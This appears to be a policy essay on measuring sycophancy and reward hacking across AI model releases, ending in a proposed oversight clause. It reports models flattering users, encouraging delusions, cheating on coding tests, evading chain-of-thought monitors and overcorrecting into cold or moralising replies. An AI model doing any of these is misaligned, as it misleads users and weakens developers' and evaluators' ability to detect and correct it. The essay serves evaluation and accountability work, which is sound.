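One kind of test checks whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. The tester asks a question with a known answer and then objects, sometimes just by asking "Are you sure?" *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which such challenges made all ten models tested less accurate. The tester should count changes from right to wrong separately from changes from wrong to right, which may be improvements. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier test, SycEval, for treating every change of answer as sycophancy.

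Another kind of test checks whether a model agrees with a false belief or an opinion that the user mentions. The model might have agreed with the opinion anyway, so the tester should ask the same question while posing as users with opposite views and see whether the answer changes.

Excessive praise is harder to score because the tester needs to know how good the user's work is. A judge model can compare the praise with the work, but it may also overrate the work.

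Testers can measure whether a model sides with the user in a personal dispute by using posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) counts a model's verdict as sycophantic if it clears the poster when the forum's readers did not. It also counts the model as sycophantic if it hears the same dispute from each side and clears both people, a check that doesn't depend on the readers being right. ELEPHANT, the benchmark that introduced these tests, found that in 48% of moral conflicts, models sided with the user whichever side the user was on.

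The four measures can rise or fall independently. A model can stay accurate while flattering the user, or abandon a correct answer without offering any praise. In Keough's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sycophantic than both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Flash on six of seven kinds of prompt, the exception being prompts in which users claimed expertise or authority.

Different tests can also show opposite trends. Early work cited in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred, while a later study of 17 models found that larger ones were better at resisting pressure. A developer that combines several measures into one score should publish each one as well, because a fall in flattery could hide a rise in giving in to pressure.

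### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

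The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results before the release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. Some OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the positive results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

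OpenAI then promised to treat behavior problems, including deception and personality, as grounds to block a launch, even if the evidence is only indirect measurements or testers' impressions and user trials look good. This commitment is conditional but has no numerical threshold. It can cover problems that nobody has a test for yet, which a trend trigger can't, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI was keeping it.

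A trend trigger would not have caught the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI had no sycophancy rate to compare. Even with a sycophancy test, a trigger that applied only to new generations, such as GPT-5, would have missed all five major updates OpenAI had made to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

A trigger that covered every update would probably have fired, since the change was large enough for OpenAI to recognize within two days of the full release. Outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI's account gives no sycophancy rate for the withdrawn version. The result would also have depended on the test, since one in which users dispute arithmetic might not have detected a model that encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. And OpenAI would have had to test the combined update, because its parts had looked harmless separately.

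User approval would have been a poor substitute for a sycophancy test because it favored the release. But approval doesn't always rise with sycophancy. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people discussed decisions with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

### Reported rates since GPT-4o

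While training its next generation, GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and rewarded the model for lower scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages, 64% lower than the latest GPT-4o's 0.145. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

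The results from real use make it less likely that the improvement was limited to the fixed test. But OpenAI doesn't say whether it measured the improvement with the same scoring method it used in training. If the methods were the same, the model may have learned to avoid the sycophancy that the scorer recognizes. The blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises a similar worry, that training against obvious sycophancy will eventually teach models to make it subtler.

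OpenAI has since published the kind of comparison that was missing in April, between versions of the same generation. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) gives safety results for the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model, including on a new test of emotional reliance. But OpenAI published the addendum on October 27, more than three weeks after releasing the update, so outsiders could not have used it to object before the release.

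Anthropic has also reported falls in sycophancy. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online fact-check, says that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower on sycophancy than Opus 4.1 in Anthropic's tests. Because the baseline for all three is an Opus model, these figures don't show how much Sonnet and Haiku improved on their own predecessors.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 had "markedly improved" on sycophancy since Sonnet 4.6. It also reported a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. A trigger based only on sycophancy would not have detected that increase.

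Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, but only Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy. OpenAI's tests covered conflicting instructions, attempts to bypass safeguards, factual errors and scheming (OpenAI, 2025). In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) used one Claude model to hold more than a thousand long conversations with each model tested and another to score them. They found that every model except OpenAI's o3 had some problem with sycophancy.

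Bowman and colleagues scored the encouragement of delusions separately. It was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models usually suggested at first that the simulated user seek help, then started encouraging the delusions after the user ignored the suggestion for a few turns.

These scores can't serve as the baseline for a trend. Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values "not meaningful" because they depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. But the result for o3 affects how to read OpenAI's figures for GPT-5. OpenAI compared the 0.040 scored by the reasoning version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o's 0.145, although it names o3 as that version's predecessor. If o3 was already much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the improvement from o3 to the reasoning version of GPT-5 was smaller than that comparison suggests.

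### One test across several generations

Keough's study applies the same sycophancy test to three generations of Google's Gemini models. The test uses 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy and scores each reply from 1 (none) to 5. The table shows the average scores without added instructions against sycophancy.

| Generation | All models, all prompts | Flash model only, demands for praise |
|---|---|---|
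| Gemini 2.0 | 1.90 | 2.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2.64 | 3.66 |
| Gemini 3.0 | 2.01 | 2.64 |

Average sycophancy rose 0.74 points from Gemini 2.0 to Gemini 2.5 (95% interval 0.64 to 0.85), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The averages cover different mixes of models because the study includes no 2.0 Pro model, but the Flash models also got worse and then recovered. A trend trigger could have fired for Gemini 2.5, while comparing only Gemini 2.0 and 3.0 would have shown almost no change.

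The judge was Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, which was also one of the models under test. Keough found no sign that it favored its own generation, and its scores mostly matched those from DeepSeek V3, a model from another company. The human check is weaker, because four of the five raters were Keough and three family members. The rise in Gemini 2.5 is probably real, but another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact figure.

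Sycophancy shows no clear trend across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user facing a decision leaned toward one option, and a judge model counted the arguments for and against that option in the reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. Since 2024 the imbalance has grown slightly with release date, but chance could explain the growth (p = 0.136). Their separate measures of agreement and flattery showed no significant trend either.

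This result doesn't contradict Keough's, because an industry-wide average can stay flat while one company's models get much worse. The result also covers only the first reply in each conversation. In Pulipaka and colleagues' longer conversations, 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. A trend trigger that used only first replies would miss most such failures, including the gradual encouragement of delusions that Bowman and colleagues saw.

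### Overcorrection

A developer can reduce sycophancy by making a model disagree more often, even when the user is right. Suppose the developer tests two models on 200 prompts where the user is wrong and 200 where the user is right.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in when the user is wrong | 40 of 200 (20%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Disputes the user when the user is right | 10 of 200 (5%) | 36 of 200 (18%) |
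| Total errors | 50 of 400 (12.5%) | 52 of 400 (13%) |

Total errors across all 400 prompts rise from 50 to 52, although a test that used only the first 200 would show a 60% fall in sycophancy. The new model disputes the user on 220 prompts, up from 170, but is no better at identifying when the user is wrong.

The effect on real users depends on how often they are right. If r is the share of cases where the user is right, the overall error rate is

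(1 − r) × (rate of giving in) + r × (rate of wrongly disputing)

The new model makes more errors than the old one whenever r is above 48%. If users are right 80% of the time, the error rate doubles from 8% to 16%.

A trigger based on total errors would not catch this in the test, where the total rises by only half a point. A separate trigger based on how often the model wrongly disputes users would catch it, because that rate rises by 13 ± 6 points.

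Pulipaka and colleagues measured another form of overcorrection, in which the model stays accurate but becomes cold. Their test, FIGS, has 500 scenarios, each with five messages from a simulated user. The judge looks for sycophancy in 390 scenarios and, in the other 110, for replies that ignore or distort what the user has shared or override the user's choices. The table calls these replies "cold".

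| Model | Instructions | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Put accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy with warmth | 24.9% | 1.8% or less |
| GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Put accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy with warmth | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Telling the eight models in the study to put accuracy first made all of them less sycophantic. All eight also gave cold replies more often, though for three of them the increase could be due to chance. About half of the cold replies were severe failures, while 93% of the remaining sycophantic replies were mild ones.

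These results show how a sycophancy score can improve while users get worse treatment. They compare the same model under different instructions, so they don't show that new generations overcorrect in the same way. The third set of instructions suggests a developer can avoid most of the overcorrection, but Pulipaka and colleagues tuned those instructions on their own test and don't claim they would work as well elsewhere.

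The study found no cases of the error in the invented example. Some scenarios gave the user new evidence that should have changed the model's answer, and no model wrongly stuck to its original one, even when told to put accuracy first. Wrongful disputes may be rarer than coldness, or those scenarios may have been too easy. A developer should measure giving in, wrongful disputes and coldness separately.

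### What carries over from reward hacking

Most of the method for comparing models still applies. The developer needs the same prompts, settings and judge for both models, bridge runs when the test changes, and enough prompts to tell a rise from noise. When Pulipaka and colleagues reran the same models, the sycophancy rates moved by 3 to 5 points and the rates of cold replies by 4 to 11 points. A trigger set at a 4-point rise could therefore fire even if the model's behavior had not changed.

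Testers can control the opportunities for sycophancy more easily than they can control the opportunities for reward hacking in most tests, because they can write every prompt to give the model a chance to flatter the user or give in to them.

A doubling rule doesn't work with scores like Keough's, because the percentage increase depends on where the scale starts. Gemini's average rose from 1.90 to 2.64, an increase of 39%, on a scale whose lowest score is 1. If the scale had started at 0, the same replies would have produced an increase of 82%. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the share of replies above a severity cutoff, as Pulipaka and colleagues do, and keeping the cutoff the same for every model.

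A rate of zero is also no longer a safe goal. A model that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test of whether it gives in to pushback, but it would be useless to a user who points out a real mistake. A trend trigger for sycophancy therefore needs a matching trigger for overcorrection, so that a developer can't avoid both by training a model to reject valid corrections.

Sycophancy labels are less certain than labels for reward hacking, where software can sometimes check whether a model opened a forbidden file. People who scored the same FIGS conversations for sycophancy reached a weighted kappa of 0.60. The judge model's agreement with people was 0.75 on the examples used to validate it and 0.63 on new ones. The judge therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but changing the judge could still produce a false trend.

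Long conversations are also hard to keep identical between models, because the simulated user responds to what each model says. A developer can instead have both models continue the same saved conversations. Anthropic does this in a related test described in *Protecting well being of users*, using conversations that older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of them, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. This method measures whether a model can recover from a bad start, so the developer would still need other tests of how often conversations go wrong in the first place.

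The definition of a new version has to be broader for sycophancy than for reward hacking. Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell by 57 points when only its instructions changed, and a developer could raise the rate just as quickly by rewriting the instructions in its app. A commitment should therefore cover changes to those instructions as well as updates like the one to GPT-4o. The developer should also test the model with the same instructions it is given in the app. Bowman and colleagues tested OpenAI's models without ChatGPT's own instructions and filters, so their results may not apply to ChatGPT.

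Finally, a rise in sycophancy is weaker evidence of harm than it may seem. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 1,500 people made choices such as how to invest money or how much to give away. The ordinary chatbot favored their initial leanings, but talking to it still moved their choices away from those leanings on average, apparently because it also raised points they had neglected. The more sycophantic chatbot moved choices away from initial leanings by less. Across tasks, the balance of arguments predicted the effect better than flattery did, so a developer worried about bad decisions should give that balance more weight than compliments.

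For ordinary advice, this supports investigating a moderate rise before restricting the model. The experiment did not cover people with delusions or in a mental health crisis, for whom a single long conversation could do serious harm. A developer should count those cases separately and respond to a smaller rise in them.

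## Writing a trend trigger that can be checked

A developer can obey the wording of a trend trigger and still release steadily worse models. It might compare each model with a poor predecessor, spread one large rise over several small releases, replace the test, or train its models on the test. The drafter has to rule out each of these explicitly, because outsiders can only check what the text specifies.

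### OpenAI's undefined limit on monitoring

OpenAI has come close to publishing a trend trigger, but without the details needed to check it. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI reported a substantial decrease in monitorability (how well a monitoring system can detect a model's misbehavior) compared with earlier models. It warned that similar decreases in future generations would probably soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI has reportedly ruled out further losses beyond a limit, but hasn't defined the limit.

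It already calculates recall, the share of misbehavior that a monitor catches, for three kinds of monitor. One reads only the model's chain of thought, another only its actions and their results, and the third everything. A checkable promise would name one of these monitors, a set of tests and the lowest acceptable recall.

The promise would also need a reference model. If OpenAI measures further losses from GPT-6 Astra, it accepts the decrease that worried it. If it measures them from GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra may already be over the limit. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which evades chain-of-thought monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. Without a numerical limit, outsiders can't tell whether that release broke the promise.

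### A sample clause

The clause below sets a level and a rise for reward hacking and attaches the same modest duty to both. The numbers are illustrative.

> Before releasing a covered model, or using it outside the team developing it, the developer will have an independent evaluator test it and two reference models on the same set of at least 1,000 tasks. The reference models are the last released model and the fixed model named in the annex, and a reward-hacking rate below 1% for either counts as 1%. The developer will publish an investigation before going ahead unless the results show with 95% confidence that the new model's reward-hacking rate is below 5% and less than 2 percentage points above each reference model's rate. The investigation must give every rate and count, the likely cause, and the explanations ruled out. The duty ends when the evaluator confirms that the investigation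 is complete, or that a revised model meets both limits on new tasks.

An annex would define a covered model and name the test, its settings and the evaluator.

The clause puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is reasonable when the penalty for weak evidence is only an investigation. A model that is truly 2 points worse than a reference has at most about a 5% chance of avoiding an investigation. But even if the new model and both references all cheat on 2% of tasks, the new model has about a 10% chance of missing the limits, so a developer with nine releases a year would carry out about one unnecessary investigation a year.

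The level and the rise trigger the same duty, so the rise matters only for models with rates below 5%. A drafter who wants a stronger response to high rates, such as restricting the model, should put that response in a separate clause.

### Which models count

A definition based on names is easy to avoid, because a developer can call a new model an update or use it only inside the company. OpenAI's releases in September 2026 included several borderline cases. OpenAI covered two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in an appendix to Astra's system card, and a week later added another appendix for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. The underlying model is the same, but dots may have different tools and instructions, and either can change how often the model cheats.

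The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) bases its rule on material changes in a model rather than on its name. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. Those that sign must update a model's risk report when they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. Such reasons include a material change in the model's behavior after it receives further training, extra tools or more computing power for each answer. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model.

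This covers small updates, but it leaves the company to judge whether a change is material before measuring its effect. The annex could instead cover any change to a model's weights, standard instructions or tools that reaches more than a set share of users. This wording would also work for a sycophancy trigger.

The drawback is frequent testing. A developer could use a shorter screening test for small updates, but that test would miss small rises, so the developer should still run the full test at least every three months.

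The clause also covers models the developer uses internally but never releases. This is practical because OpenAI already runs alignment tests that can block internal use of Astra models. But publishing an investigation could reveal an unannounced model to competitors. The annex could let the developer withhold the model's name and capabilities until release, as long as it publishes the rates and the likely cause on time.

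### Choosing the reference model

The EU code has the closest existing rule on reference models, although it uses the comparison to relax requirements. A company can skip some of them if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" for a particular risk, such as loss of control.

A model can serve as a reference only if it passed the full risk assessment or was on the market before the code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm. Second, it scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight tests, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor capability gains that don't materially add to the risk. Third, the company knows of no other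 difference, including in the model's propensities, that would materially increase the risk.

If a model qualifies, the company doesn't need independent outsiders to test it for that risk and is exempt from any requirement to publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the usual six-monthly updates.

The code requires a reference model to have acceptable risks, so it combines a comparison with a kind of level. But the company can choose any qualifying model, so it has a reason to pick the riskiest one. The exception for older models is also generous. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which hacked Anthropic's impossible tasks about 80% of the time, meets the first condition by its release date alone. Anthropic could use it as a reference for loss of control only if it had no grounds to think the model's risks were unacceptable,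 but the code sets no number for what is unacceptable.

If a reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped. At six weeks per release, four more models could come out in that time.

The sample clause leaves the developer less choice. The 5% level applies to a new model even if its predecessor exceeded it, and the fixed reference guards against many small rises. Suppose a developer tests each model on 1,000 tasks, and the measured rate starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point with each release. Under the clause, comparison with the last release would not require an investigation before the rate reached 4%. At that point, the developer could no longer show that the rate was below 5%. Comparison with the 1% model would require an investigation at 2.5%, three releases earlier. Only released models can be references, so a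 canceled model like GPT-6.1 Astra can't make its successor look better.

A developer could still choose a poor fixed reference model when it signs the commitment. It should publish that model's rate when it signs, and later replace the model only with one that has a lower rate.

The annex must also specify the exact version of each reference model. The comparison figures in OpenAI's system card may come from later versions of older models, so they may differ from the rates at launch. Updating a reference model could move the baseline without anyone noticing. Under the EU code, comparisons between models refer to a single version of each. Following that rule requires keeping old models working, possibly for years, and giving the evaluator access to them.

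### When a good model becomes a burden

A rule that compares each model only with the previous release can also be unfair to a developer that releases one unusually well-behaved model. Suppose four models in a row cheat on 3%, 3%, 0.2% and 1.8% of 1,000 tasks each. The fourth cheats less often than the first two, but its rate is nine times the third's, so a rule that fires when the rate doubles would fire. A developer that expected this might avoid releasing the third model, or look less hard for cheating in it.

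Treating any reference rate below 1% as 1% largely solves the problem. The fourth model is then 0.8 points above the reference instead of 1.6, and with 1,000 tasks the developer can show that the rise is less than 2 points, which it could not do without this 1% floor. The drawback is that nobody has to investigate a ninefold increase, which might be an early sign of a fault in training. A drafter who cares more about early warnings could lower the floor to 0.5%, but would need more tasks to avoid frequent false alarms.

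The EU code avoids this unfairness by letting a company keep an older, riskier model as its reference after releasing a safer one. But this also means the company never has to maintain an improvement.

### Changing the test

Testers have good reasons to replace old tests, and a developer could use those reasons to justify replacing a test to hide a rise. The Scale AI audit used version 1.0 of SWE-bench Pro. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites an article whose title describes a second version as "a cleaner, harder-to-game coding benchmark".

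The annex should therefore require bridge runs, in which the evaluator runs the new model and both references on both the old and new versions of the test. The old version should stay in force until these runs are finished. If the new model failed to meet the limits on either version, the developer would have to investigate. If the references' old results are still usable, changing the test requires about 4,000 runs instead of 1,000.

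OpenAI did part of this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment tests and published Astra's results on the new versions. It had also dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored too well for the tests to be useful. Dropping them makes sense for measuring further progress, but a test that every recent model passes can still show that the next one has got worse. A developer shouldn't be able to drop such a test from a trend trigger just because the results have been good.

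Repairing a loophole can also change how hard a task is. In one task that Luo and colleagues repaired, models had to reconstruct a technical description of an industrial robot. Three models had downloaded the description from different public sources, so the researchers had to block all outside network access instead of individual addresses. Each model then made three new attempts, and only one attempt, by Claude Fable 5, succeeded. After a repair, the evaluator should check that at least one model can still solve the task without exploiting a loophole.

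### Training on the test

A developer can lower the rate by training its model on the test tasks or on close copies of them. Scale AI took its SWE-bench Pro sample from 731 public tasks, which any developer can download. The EU code's examples of good practice include keeping training and test data separate and respecting "canary strings", unique pieces of text that testers put in their files so developers can filter those files out of training data. Neither practice prevents a developer from writing its own tasks that closely resemble the test.

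Private tasks give stronger protection. When OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), it took half of the attacks from an attacking model it hadn't used to generate training data. That half showed whether the training worked on unfamiliar attacks.

The evaluator could keep the scored tasks private and publish a smaller set for anyone to rerun. If a new model cheated on 1% of the public tasks and 6% of the private ones, while the reference models cheated equally often on both sets, the developer would need to explain the difference.

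Keeping the tasks private means outsiders have to trust the evaluator's figures, and it makes investigating harder. The EU code bars companies from storing or analyzing the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission, but a developer can't easily explain why its model cheated without reading the transcripts. The evaluator could release a sample of transcripts and then retire the tasks they came from. It would need a steady supply of new tasks and some way to show that they are comparable with the ones they replace.

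### Counting the cheating

The annex has to state which runs the evaluator reads and how bad a run must be to count. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long software projects, offers one example of how to do both. A judge model read all 1,300 valid runs, including failures, and gave each a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Including the failed runs matters because no combination of model and harness solved more than 30% of tasks on the first attempt.

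A score of about 0.3 marks the first step toward an exploit, such as opening a solution file. A score of 0.85 or more means the submitted work contains a deliberate workaround for the checker. A developer that moved its cutoff from 0.3 to 0.85 between models could make the rate fall without changing the model's behavior, so the commitment should fix the cutoff in advance. Two cutoffs would show whether serious cases were increasing while minor ones fell, but each would need its own limit.

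The 1,300 runs cover only 20 tasks. The sample clause requires 1,000 tasks instead of 1,000 runs so that a developer can't reach the number by repeating a few favorable tasks. Running that many tasks is expensive, and few tests are large enough. Even the full public set of SWE-bench Pro has fewer than 1,000 tasks.

### Who runs the test

A developer that runs its own test can choose the settings, test several candidates and report only the best. An outside evaluator makes this harder, but only with enough time and access. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. If models are released every six weeks, as at the Opus pace, that is four of the six weeks between releases.

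In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, who work inside a developer. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could test models before internal use, see how many candidates the developer tried and confirm that the released version was the one they tested.

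The pledges don't specify how such evaluators would apply a trend trigger, so the commitment would still have to give them the right to choose the private tasks, read failed runs and publish the rate without the developer's approval. It should also give them fixed terms, so that the developer can't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one after a bad result.

Working inside a company for a long time may also weaken an evaluator's independence. The EU code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. An organization that got most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet that standard. Several developers could pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, though this would take time to arrange and give more people access to sensitive models.

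The EU code also contains an exception that a trend trigger shouldn't copy. A company can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example through a call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It then only has to account for the extra uncertainty. A developer that offered evaluators unattractive terms could end up testing its own model. Under the sample clause, a developer without an evaluator can't show that it meets the limits, so it has to investigate. Since the evaluator must also confirm that the investigation is complete, the annex should name a substitute evaluator.

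### What the developer publishes

Along with the percentages, a reader needs the number of tasks and cases for each model, the exact versions, the settings and the number of candidates tested.

Sample transcripts help, but a handful will probably miss an uncommon behavior. Under the EU code, a company must give regulators at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheats on 4% of tasks, five samples have only an 18% chance of including a case. The evaluator should therefore be able to read every transcript, even if the public sees only some of them. Publishing them all would expose the private tasks, making them unusable for future private testing, and might teach other developers' models how to cheat.

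When outside evaluators study a model already on the market, the EU code lets the company delay publication of their findings by up to 30 business days (six weeks), or longer in exceptional cases. That is long enough for the next model to come out first. The sample clause avoids this by requiring publication before the developer goes ahead.

### What ends the duty

If a developer promises only to investigate, it could satisfy that promise with one paragraph blaming an unspecified training problem. The sample clause therefore requires the developer to report the likely cause and the explanations it ruled out. The evaluator judges whether the investigation is complete, but not whether the model is safe enough to release.

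If the developer doesn't find the cause, the annex could let it go ahead after 30 days, provided it publishes what it tested and admits that the cause is still unknown. This keeps the duty modest but lets a developer wait out the deadline, so the evaluator should be able to refuse confirmation if the developer hasn't done the work it described.

The developer's other option is to revise the model until it meets the limits. It might do this by training away the exact cheats that the evaluator found, so the clause requires new tasks. The annex should also cap the number of retests or require stronger evidence each time, so that a developer can't keep submitting revisions until one passes by luck. Even a genuine pass needs the checks described earlier, for whether the model recognizes the test and whether the behavior has changed form, before the developer cites it as evidence of safety.

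### The clause applied to SWE-bench Pro

The table applies the clause's limits to the results of Luo and colleagues, but not its 1,000-task minimum, which none of these tests met. Each rate is a share of all tasks tested. Each limit in the third column holds with 95% confidence, and the first model in each series is the fixed reference.

| Model | Tasks with violations | Lower and upper limits | Result |
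|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 of 70 (31%) | 23% to 41% | fires on the level |
| Claude Fable 5 | 39 of 70 (56%) | 46% to 65% | fires on both |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 of 70 (5.7%) | 2.6% to 12.1% | too weak to decide |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 2 of 104 (1.9%) | 0.6% to 5.6% | too weak to decide |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 of 104 (68%) | 60% to 75% | fires on both |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 104 (0%) | 0% to 2.5% | clears, if the failed runs are clean |

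The result for Opus 4.7 doesn't depend on its three attempts per task. Its 22 violating tasks mean at least 22 violating attempts out of 210, or 10.5%, which is clearly above 5%. Anthropic would have had to publish an investigation before releasing the model, and another before releasing Fable 5.

Fable 5.1 is much harder to judge because its rate could plausibly be on either side of 5%, and it failed 34 tasks that the judges never read. The clause puts the burden on the developer, so Anthropic would have to investigate or run a larger test. An investigation could also establish whether the model's large apparent improvement came from training or from reduced access to the answers, though the requirement may seem harsh after such an improvement.

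GPT-5.1 Codex misses the level only because the test is small. With the same rate on 1,000 tasks, the upper limit would be about 2.8% and the model would meet the level. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly misses it. METR was already testing Sol in June 2026, but Scale AI didn't publish its audit until September. Under the clause, the public would have had the rate and OpenAI's explanation before the release.

Only GPT-6 Astra could clear. The judges didn't read its eight failed runs, and if Astra cheated in two of them, the upper limit would rise to 5.6% and OpenAI would have to investigate. For Astra to clear, the evaluator would also have to give Astra and Sol the same access to the answers, which the audit didn't do.

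The audit also has no SWE-bench Pro results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released between GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol. The clause would have required tests of both, which might have shown the rise earlier.

In the SWE-bench Pro series, no model exceeds the rise limit without also exceeding the level limit. The audit's results on MCP Atlas, a test of how well models use outside tools, come closer to the case the rise limit is meant to catch. On the tasks that all the compared OpenAI models passed, the violation rate went from 1 of 184 for GPT-5.4 to 7 of 184 (3.8%) for GPT-5.5. That is under the 5% level but 2.8 points above the 1% floor, so OpenAI would have to investigate. Over all 500 tasks, the rates are 0.2% and 1.4%, and GPT-5.5 would stay within both limits. But the judges read none of GPT-5.5's 225 failed runs, so these lower rates may leave out some of the cheating.
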